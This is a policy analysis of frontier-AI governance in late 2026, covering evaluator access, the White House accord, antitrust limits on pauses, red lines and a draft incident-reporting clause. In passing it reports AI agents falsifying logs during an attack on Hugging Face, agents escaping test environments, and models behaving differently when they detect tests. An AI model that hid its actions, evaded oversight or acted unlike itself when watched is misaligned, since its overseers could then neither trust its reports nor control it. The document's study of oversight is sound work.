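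### The moves of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His main reasons were the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said he did not want to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

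1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, and reports incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

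Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compared these evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own employees. He admitted that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right" but proposed no policy of his own, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Altman's pledge was faster but less specific than Gorbachev's 1991 reply to Bush, which took eight days and named the weapons Gorbachev would give up. Altman had not said what evaluators would see.

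Employees also put pressure on their companies. Amodei's essay links to an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and uses the same phrase. The letter isn't binding, but companies can't build models without their researchers, who can leave for a rival.

Amodei thinks recruitment is one of the main ways safety practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He wrote that after a few such messages, other companies almost always became more interested in the practice, though his account is the only evidence so far. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to get hired by Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its appeal.

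The third move of the month was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs xAI's models. The accord is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, found no new legal requirements in it.

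Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent board committee will receive reports from both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the text neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, so one company could hire specialists for six months and another could hire an accountant for a week. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai, who runs an assessment firm, asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a stricter rule, but she is right that the accord leaves a gap.

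Google, Meta and xAI all signed the accord at the White House but stayed out of the Paris Call six weeks later. They may have found the accord easier to sign because it requires less of them publicly, or because a request from their own president is harder to refuse. A foreign government that wants a commitment from these companies might have more success asking for one that also satisfies the accord.

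### What companies had done by early December

| Promise | Done by 4 December | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (12 September) | A METR team had started work by 15 October | Other evaluators have less access |
| OpenAI's pledge to match (12 September) | Agreements with four assessors on 16 November | Access well below an employee's |
| Outside auditors under the accord (29 September) | The White House and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December | Companies must hire them by 31 December |
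| Board committees under the accord (29 September) | The same meeting set a target date | First reviews due by 31 January 2027 |

Anthropic started its embedded evaluations with Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, but was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

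METR has more independence. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted content.

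Other evaluators face stricter terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what it understands about its systems and what its evaluators understand.

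An early test of such access came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

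Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. He may be right, but anyone who hides evidence of their own speed can make the same argument. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than trusting Anthropic's alone. The project began before the September pledge and compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, so it can't show whether the call for pacing has slowed anything.

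OpenAI had a rougher start. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them, and Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to.

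On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for about six weeks, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of its models.

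In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its duties under the White House accord, which is less demanding than Altman's pledge.

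Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and cannot confirm it independently, it may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Other companies could easily copy that last term, because it reveals no secrets but lets readers know when a company has declined to attest to something.

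The White House accord moved more slowly. On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

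### A conditional commitment among four companies

A company can bring in embedded evaluators on its own. Slowing down alone is harder, because the company may fall behind competitors that don't. One answer is a conditional commitment, and OpenAI has made two rather loose ones. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first, but it didn't name anyone to decide when that had happened. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework instead lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

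In a tighter version, four companies, A to D, could consider promising to keep each new frontier model out of internal use until outsiders have tested it for 60 days. If at least three keep the promise, the lower risk is worth 5 to every company, including one that stays out. Each company that keeps it loses 2. If one company stays out, it also takes business worth 1 from each of the others.

| Outcome | Each company that joins | A company that stays out |
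|---|---|---|
| No promise takes effect | 0 | 0 |
| Three join | 2 | 8 |
| All four join | 3 | – |

If the promise takes effect only when all four companies have signed, D gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing, so it signs. If three signatures are enough and the other three have signed, D gets 8 by refusing, so it stays out. All four companies face that temptation, and if two give in, the promise never takes effect.

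Requiring all four companies to sign also has a drawback, because one may refuse for reasons of its own. If each is 80 per cent likely to sign and they decide independently, there is a 41 per cent chance that all four sign and an 82 per cent chance that at least three do. A government could make a trigger of three safe by removing the benefit of staying out. If it bought AI only from companies that had joined, and the lost contracts were worth 6 to D, staying out would be worth 2 to D and joining would be worth 3.

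Suppose an agreement among four AI companies takes effect only when all four have signed the same text and admitted evaluators. One company can then sign first without being bound before the others. This avoids the deadlock in which each company would act if another did, but none goes first.

Because the companies shouldn't decide for themselves whether the condition holds, each company's evaluators could send a yes or no to a public testing institute, which would announce when the promise takes effect. If the last signature arrives on 10 March and the institute confirms it by the end of the month, the promise takes effect on 1 April.

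**Duration.** The promise would last six months, which is long enough to test the arrangement and short enough to limit the lead a company could gain by cheating in secret. It would end on 30 September unless all four renewed it. A company with doubts could also wait for the promise to expire instead of breaking it.

A company may withdraw from the promise after 45 days' public notice, and its withdrawal also releases the others. If company C gives notice on 1 July, it leaves on 15 August, and a model it finished on 10 July would have had only 36 days of testing. The text should therefore require any test already under way to run its full 60 days, in this case until 8 September. Otherwise, companies will time their withdrawals to suit their products. The institute should also be able to suspend the promise for everyone if a fifth company deploys a more capable model.

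The example leaves out the hardest part, which is whether evaluators would know about every new model. METR can examine a training run that OpenAI shows it, but neither METR nor a public institute could certify with much confidence that OpenAI had no other training runs.

### When a pause looks like a cartel

Such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. If four companies agreed to hold back new models, a court could see that as limiting output, whatever their motive.

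Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) raised this antitrust problem after Anthropic suggested a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), found that fear of an antitrust case may also deter companies from testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even when that would clearly help. So the law can discourage useful cooperation without forbidding it. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry, which gives company lawyers another reason for caution.

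An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. They would not need Congress for this. But the guidance wouldn't bind courts, and customers or smaller rivals could still sue. Congress could go further and create a safe harbour, a defined set of activities for which companies would not face liability.

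A safe harbour from competition law would have to be narrow, because companies that meet to discuss standards may end up discussing prices, and four leading developers could write a safety rule that a small competitor cannot afford to follow. The safe harbour could cover shared tests, incident reports and holds that an outside body certifies, and exclude any exchange of information about prices, customers or launch dates. The White House accord already has its signatories meet regularly to develop standards. Trump's signature does not change the Sherman Act, so they would be wise to have lawyers at those meetings.

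Companies can avoid much of the competition-law problem by acting separately. Anthropic did not need an agreement with other companies to admit METR, and OpenAI did not need one to follow. A law requiring every developer to wait 60 days would also solve the problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. A company that wants the industry to slow down therefore has its own reason, under competition law, to ask for legislation.

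### Do promises hold back laws?

Critics suspect that companies make promises to keep governments from regulating them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published five days after Amodei's essay, Dave Karpf agreed with him about the race to the bottom but asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public.

There is evidence for the suspicion. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports that the AI industry has pressed Congress to override state AI laws, and that both Meta and a group called Leading the Future set up political funds to support candidates. In May 2026, a draft presidential order would have given the government 90 days to review new models. Trump delayed signing it after investors and others objected, and the order he signed in June allows 30 days, PPC Land (2026) reported. In the autumn he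 praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and offered the accord while others were asking for regulation. OpenAI also used that accord to describe a reduced version of its own pledge, which fits the suspicion.

Anthropic's record, by contrast, suggests that it isn't only trying to avoid regulation. The Decoder reported that the company had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois before saying that transparency laws were no longer enough. In June, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing by outsiders, with a government agency able to block a dangerous model. In November he outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on fully automated AI development, and control over the pace of progress. He opposed a broad ban on state laws and wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause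 through carelessness.

Other critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of wanting rules so strict that only large companies could comply, especially rules against openly released models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted this reaction. The two accusations cannot both explain the same proposal, though a company could resist rules that cost it money and support rules that hurt its competitors. Requiring tests only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue would address most of the second accusation, because small developers would be exempt.

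The charge seems to be fair against parts of the industry but a weak argument against promises in general. The Seoul frameworks made California's law easier to write, since legislators could require a document that companies already knew how to produce. The best test of a company is whether it supports a law that would make its promise binding. Anthropic has largely passed that test. A bill based on the accord's four layers would test the other signatories.

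### Developers in a rival state

A company can set an example for developers in another country, and Zhipu AI's signature at Seoul shows that a Chinese company may sign a voluntary agreement. But one company cannot make foreign developers comply. Even a perfect agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI would leave every laboratory in China free to continue, and the American companies would have no embedded evaluators there.

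According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports slowing China's AI development by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by better protecting models from theft. He believes the American lead is large enough to allow some caution. If so, American companies could slow down for a while without any promise from Beijing.

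Beijing already distrusts American safety proposals because of the chip controls. Global Times, quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A state newspaper would probably have objected to any American proposal, but Amodei's plan did call for Chinese developers to accept a slower race while keeping them behind. Judging by the models of AI races, followers have little reason to accept such terms.

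Trump rejected a slowdown too, saying "whoever wins AI wins". American companies can still give the American and Chinese governments a basis for cooperation. If METR and Apollo develop a way to check a developer's promises without exposing its secrets, a Chinese institute could use the same method in Hangzhou, and neither government would have to send inspectors to the other's country.

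## Choosing what to ask for first and wording it so that it can be checked

On 24 November, the day after the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A government with one meeting to host or one draft to circulate has to choose among such requests, then word its choice so that a signatory can't satisfy it by doing nothing.

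### Five places to start

The times in the table run from the start of work to a first usable result. They are rough judgements, based where possible on how long similar work has taken.

| Starting point | Time needed | Cost to the leading powers | Ease of checking | What it makes possible next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | About four months | Low | Easy, since the report either appears or doesn't | Agreed facts for later talks |
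| Incident reporting | Six months to a year | Low to moderate, mainly lawsuits and embarrassment | Partial, since victims can expose some omissions | Tests based on real failures |
| Common evaluations | One to two years | Moderate, since testers need access to models | Good for models that testers can reach | Capability thresholds that mean the same everywhere |
| A few prohibitions | One summit for an easy line, years for a hard one | From almost nothing to very high | Depends on the line | Agreed grounds for penalties |
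| Treaty with an institution | Three years or more | High | Good only if inspectors can enter sites | Lasting duties and permanent inspectors |

The figure for scientific assessment comes from the UN's Scientific Panel, which published its preliminary report four months after it first met. The nearest precedent for a treaty is the first binding AI treaty, negotiated under the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Negotiations began in spring 2022, according to GPPi, a Berlin think tank, and the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. The process took almost two and a half years, mostly among friendly governments, and the treaty created no inspectors. A treaty on frontier models would need the United States and China, and would probably take longer.

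Prohibitions vary the most in how much they require parties to give up. Biden and Xi gave up almost nothing when they made the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, but a ban on AI that improves itself would interfere with work frontier companies are already doing.

Incident reporting looks like the best first request, because it takes few resources and doesn't need every country to take part. Its main weakness is that reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so it would not prevent a first catastrophe. Shared evaluations can detect danger earlier, but they depend on access that companies can refuse. The two work well together, because each incident gives testers something to look for. After an agent escapes from a test environment, for example, institutes in several countries can write a test for escape and run it on other models.

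Scientific assessment needs no new request, since the Panel already has a mandate. It mostly needs better data, which incident reports would supply.

### Do soft steps help or delay?

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) makes a well-known case for starting with soft law. It describes international rules as varying in three ways: how strongly they oblige, how precisely they are written, and how far governments let a third party interpret and apply them. Hard law is strong on all three, while soft law is weaker on at least one. Governments can negotiate soft law faster, give up less control, and learn from it when nobody yet knows how a rule will work. Abbott and Snidal thought soft law was sometimes a step toward a binding rule and sometimes the better final arrangement.

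AI companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to write safety frameworks, and a California law requiring them took effect less than two years later.

The opposing view is that non-binding steps use up time and attention while the technology advances. GPPi cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast majority of them already non-binding. When the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended in November, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states thought it "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the warnings from technology executives demand urgent international legal efforts.

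Geneva is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because the proposal that stalled there was for hard law. The worry about attention is more convincing. A small foreign ministry may have one or two officials for AI, and if they work on a declaration for a year, they can't work on anything else. Reluctant governments can also point to a weak text when others ask for more.

Precise texts attract fewer signatures, even when they are non-binding. At two summits on military AI, in 2023 and 2024, around 60 nations endorsed a modest, non-binding "blueprint for action". At the next one, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 non-binding principles, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable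 endorsing more concrete policies. Strains between the United States and Europe also made countries hesitate, so precision explains only part of the drop in signatures.

Abbott and Snidal's three scales suggest a way to settle the dispute, since a first request can be low on obligation and high on precision. If a company voluntarily promises to report an attack within 72 hours, no court can enforce the promise, but everyone can see whether the report came in time. A treaty duty to cooperate "as appropriate" is legally binding but so vague that it is almost impossible to break. A proposer who chooses the precise voluntary text should expect fewer signatures at first and set a date for deciding whether to make it law.

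### How far the call for red lines got

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, starts with prohibitions. It has more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. It called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", which are specific bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, and to back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its organisers describe such bans as the lowest common denominator, on which even rival states can agree.

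The campaign suggested that states endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the declaration there contained only voluntary aims. It suggested that the Global Dialogue then define a clear list in Geneva in July, but the co-chairs' summary of that meeting instead recorded disagreement about the scope of AI governance. It also suggested that the Scientific Panel publish a brief on verifiable red lines. The panel came closer to doing its part, publishing a brief on loss of human control.

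Finally, by the end of the year, the General Assembly could invite negotiations or a group of ministers could launch them. On 23 November, Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions. By 4 December, with less than four weeks left, governments were almost certain to miss the deadline.

The campaign did keep the idea under discussion. By its own account, it has engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops. Participants in every workshop raised the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The campaign takes this as a sign of convergence, although people who attend workshops on red lines have probably read the same literature. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines, according to *UN rights chief calls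 for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026) adds that he wanted independent verification.

The call itself contains no red lines. Its organisers left the definitions to scientists and diplomats, which made the text easy to sign but gave governments nothing specific to accept or refuse. The examples on the campaign's website still need much work. One would prohibit systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A company could get around that with a blanket approval, and nobody has said how much improvement is significant.

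Specialists could draft one red line at a time. In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began a list of ways to misuse AI in its field. Red lines are also easier to check if developers carry the burden of proof. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese and Western scientists proposed in 2024 that developers should use tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a line. An inspector could then examine the developer's evidence instead of searching for a violation. Someone would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough, which is a hard scientific problem for the most capable models.

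### Would it be faster to enforce existing law?

Spielkamp, the head of AlgorithmWatch, would start with existing laws. He told cash.ch that politicians overlook that they are losing control of the companies that make the technology. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if chief executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

He is probably right that a penalty would get more attention than a declaration, but existing laws fit the new incidents badly. Hacking laws generally require intent to gain access, which a prosecutor may struggle to prove when an AI agent broke in without instructions. The EU's AI Act allows fines but no prison sentences, and fines are usually capped at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so only a company with a turnover of at least €33 billion could be fined €1 billion.

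Governments can bring cases and negotiate at the same time, since investigators do the first and diplomats do the second. An early case would also help the negotiators. If the European Commission found that a company had reported an incident too late and the company replied that the incident wasn't "serious", the people drafting an international text would learn that they needed to define "serious" more precisely.

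### Do treaties change what states do?

The evidence on treaties gives some support to Spielkamp's emphasis on penalties. Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature drafters could control that seemed able to improve results in these other fields.

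The review also found that treaties that have an effect seem to work more through social pressure and shared norms than through slow legal processes. Voluntary texts can create social pressure too, so they may also have an effect.

The finding needs some caution because governments don't join treaties at random, so researchers struggle to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons for joining it. A treaty may also change how non-members behave, in which case comparing them with members would understate its effect. The Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out, shows that an environmental treaty can succeed.

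A high rate of compliance can also be misleading. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states keep most of their agreements without much enforcement, but argued that this is often because the agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway. They used "depth" to mean how much an agreement changes what states would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement creates a stronger temptation to cheat, so it needs a stronger punishment.

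Judging rules by compliance alone can favour a rule that changes nothing. Suppose ten developers each take ten days to report a serious incident. If the rule allowed 30 days, all ten would comply without reporting any sooner. If it allowed three days, and seven developers reported on the third day while the other three still took ten, compliance would be only 70 per cent, but the average delay would fall from 10 days to 5.1.

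*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), to which Downs and his colleagues were responding, argued that states usually break treaties because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to comply, or they need more time. On that view, help works better than punishment. Both arguments apply to AI. A country without a testing institute needs money and training before it can keep a promise to test models, while a leading developer has the money and skills but may still prefer not to report an attack.

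### Six parts of a checkable commitment

A commitment is checkable if an outsider can find six things in its text.

1. **Who:** a named company, ministry or institute. If "signatories" have a duty together, each can wait for the others.
2. **Does what:** an act that somebody could photograph or count, such as sending a report. "Strengthen" and "support" don't describe an act.
3. **When triggered:** the event that starts the duty, such as an intrusion or a test score.
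4. **By what date:** the day on which the duty begins to apply, and the time allowed after each trigger.
5. **Checked by whom:** a person or body outside the promising organisation that has enough access to find out.
6. **With what consequence:** anything from a name in a public report to a lost contract or a fine.

Most of the 2026 texts contain one or two of these elements. The Call for Control asks governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). It names a broad group of actors and an act, but no trigger, date, checker or consequence. The Bridgetown summit's written call urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).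 It sets no minimum amount, so a foundation could comply by giving one extra dollar. The White House accord's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors is better because it names six companies, an act and a date, but it has no penalty for a company that is late.

### One promise, reworded

In the Paris Call, governments promised to improve early alerts and reports of serious incidents. One of them could keep that promise by opening a new email address. A stricter version, written for the companies that signed, might read:

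> From 1 July 2027, each signatory company shall report every serious AI incident to the testing institute that the signatories choose, within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect it. A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system enters, alters or disables a computer system without the owner's permission, or continues to act after an authorised person has ordered it to stop. The institute shall warn every affected country within a further 24 hours. Once a year, without notice, it shall test each company with an invented incident and publish how long the company took to report it. If a company conceals an incident or reports it late, the institute shall name the company, and the signatory governments shall not sign new contracts with it until it has filed a full report.

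The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would exclude authorised security tests, because the owner has given permission, and ordinary mistakes such as a wrong answer. It would also exclude near misses, in which an agent tries to escape and fails. Companies could report these once a year if nobody needs an urgent warning.

The 72-hour limit matches the one in New York's RAISE Act, which will require large developers to report safety incidents within that time. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. A company that has to meet New York's limit can hardly call the same limit impossible elsewhere. But by the standard of Downs and his colleagues, the limit would add little for such a company. The useful change is in who must be warned,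 because New York's law doesn't require a company to warn, for example, a hospital network in Canada.

In the yearly test, the institute would send the company a realistic complaint from an invented victim, then record how long the company took to report it and how long the warning took to reach Nairobi. If the company reported after 60 hours but the warning took another four days to arrive, the company would pass and the institute would fail. These drills measure readiness, but a dishonest company could pass every one and still hide a real attack, so someone also has to check its records.

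### Which words would rivals contest?

| Contested words | Likely objection | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | Washington prefers "super intelligence", which could mean fewer systems | List example incidents in an annex and leave the technology unnamed |
| "serious" | Companies fear having to report trivial events | Start with unauthorised entry alone and add other incidents after a year |
| "the testing institute that the signatories choose" | Neither Washington nor Beijing wants its companies reporting to a foreign body | The company tells its own government, which forwards a warning |
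| "good reason to suspect" | Lawyers may treat an early report as an admission of guilt | State that a report admits nothing, and allow 30 days for the full account |
| "every" | Both governments will want to protect military and intelligence work | Exempt deliberate state operations but not systems that have escaped control |
| "publish" | Details could reveal secrets or help attackers | Publish only the number of incidents and the reporting times |
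| "shall sign no new contracts" | Washington may see a trade barrier | Name the company and leave purchasing to each government |

A negotiator should decide which terms to give up first. The ban on contracts can be dropped early, since the evidence on social pressure suggests that publicity alone may have some effect. "Shall" can become "will" if that persuades a government that rejects binding rules to join. The time limit and the outside recipient are worth defending much longer, because nobody can tell that a report is late without a time limit, or that it is missing without a recipient outside the company.

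The exemption for state operations leaves the largest gap, but no American or Chinese government is likely to sign without it. Governments would find it awkward to invoke publicly, because using it to explain why they had sent no warning would mean admitting to an attack.

### What can outsiders verify now?

The clause depends on checks that are already possible. METR's staff can read many of Anthropic's internal systems, so they can compare what happened with what the company reported. Other companies could grant the same access without new technology. But test results have become harder to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by Bengio, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in real use.

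Even a small team can sample incident logs. Suppose a company records 200 security events in a year, and five of them are serious incidents that it has hidden. An evaluator who examines 40 events at random has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If the company has hidden only one, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect repeated concealment than a single hidden incident.

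The calculation also depends on the log being complete. OpenAI's agents falsified logs during the attack on Hugging Face, so companies should copy each entry immediately to a store that neither the agents nor ordinary employees can change.

Large computing sites are difficult to hide. Since November 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, has published estimates of the size of major AI data centres, using satellite images and building permits. The cooling equipment on a roof gives a fair idea of how much power the chips inside consume, but not of what they are doing.

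In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) studied how governments might close that gap. They described six largely independent methods for checking work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through protected channels for whistleblowers. Because the methods overlap, a cheat would have to defeat several at once. But the researchers found that many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been through serious attempts to break them.

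These methods can't check every promise. An inspector can't count the copies of a stolen model or know that a developer has found a way to train with far fewer chips. A small secret project on ordinary computers would probably go unnoticed. These gaps matter most for an agreement to limit capability.

Governments that want such a limit could still write it down now and delay its start until they can check it. The limit might take effect six months after inspectors from both sides have shown, at two large data centres in each country, that they can tell training from ordinary use. Each government would then know what its engineers had to build, and neither would have to follow the limit with only the other's promise to rely on.

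## Signals that a step is working

Outsiders who can check a promise still have to judge whether it is bringing shared rules closer. Binding rules may be years away, and the sponsor of a step must decide long before then whether to keep working on it. Until then, the sponsor can watch for attention, formal support, changed conduct, and conduct that holds up when tested.

### Four kinds of signal

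Attention means leaders, executives or journalists talk about the problem. Formal support means governments or companies sign a text, vote for it or promise to follow it. Changed conduct means they do something they were not doing before, such as warning a rival or giving an evaluator access. Conduct survives a test if it continues after a crisis, an election or a rival's gain makes it tempting to stop.

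Attention and formal support usually come first because they take little effort. A speechwriter can add a paragraph on AI in an hour, and a minister can sign a declaration after a short legal review. A government that intends to do nothing more can still do both, so neither is much evidence of its intentions. Changing conduct takes staff, money or access to secrets, and observers can test the change only once it has begun.

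Parties can also abandon a commitment after keeping it for a time. In 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union were both observing the first nuclear test moratorium, and an observer might reasonably have expected a treaty soon, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it no longer wanted to stop while competitors continued.

### What 135 speeches show

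Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Leaders have little time to speak, so mentioning AI usually means leaving something else out. Most of these countries' foreign ministries probably now have an official who has thought about AI and would read a draft. A government looking for partners in 2017 would have had few such officials to approach.

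The count includes both supporters and opponents of international rules, so Trump's speech counts as a mention even though it rejected international control of AI. It is also unclear what Gill counted. He told Goldberg that the countries had mentioned AI, "including its risks", but in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* the figure is for leaders who raised concerns. A leader who praised AI in schools and briefly mentioned one danger would fit the first description better than the second.

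Far fewer governments have gone beyond speeches. By November, 32 states supported the Call for Control, compared with the 135 that had talked about AI. The hosts of the Bridgetown summit wanted about $3 billion in initial pledges for Guterres's capacity-building fund, but their declaration listed no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

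The speech count doesn't show what caused the rise either. Gill linked the growing concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked websites. If 2027 brings no comparable incident, fewer leaders may mention AI even while their officials set up testing institutes.

### How much should one event count?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an event should change a step's estimated chance of success. It starts with the estimate before the event, then compares how often such an event happens when a step succeeds and when one fails. The numbers below are illustrative because there have been too few AI agreements to estimate real ones.

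Suppose 20 out of 100 comparable steps lead to binding rules and 80 do not. A new country signs in 18 of the 20 successes (90 per cent) and 56 of the 80 failures (70 per cent). Of the 74 steps that gain a signature, 18 succeed, so a new signature should raise the estimated chance of binding rules from 20 per cent to about 24 per cent.

Suppose that a government reports a real incident through an agreed channel in 10 of 20 successes (50 per cent) and 4 of 80 failures (5 per cent). When such a report appears, the estimated chance that the step is working rises to about 71 per cent, because 10 of the 14 cases with a report are successes.

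| Event | Seen in successes | Seen in failures | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
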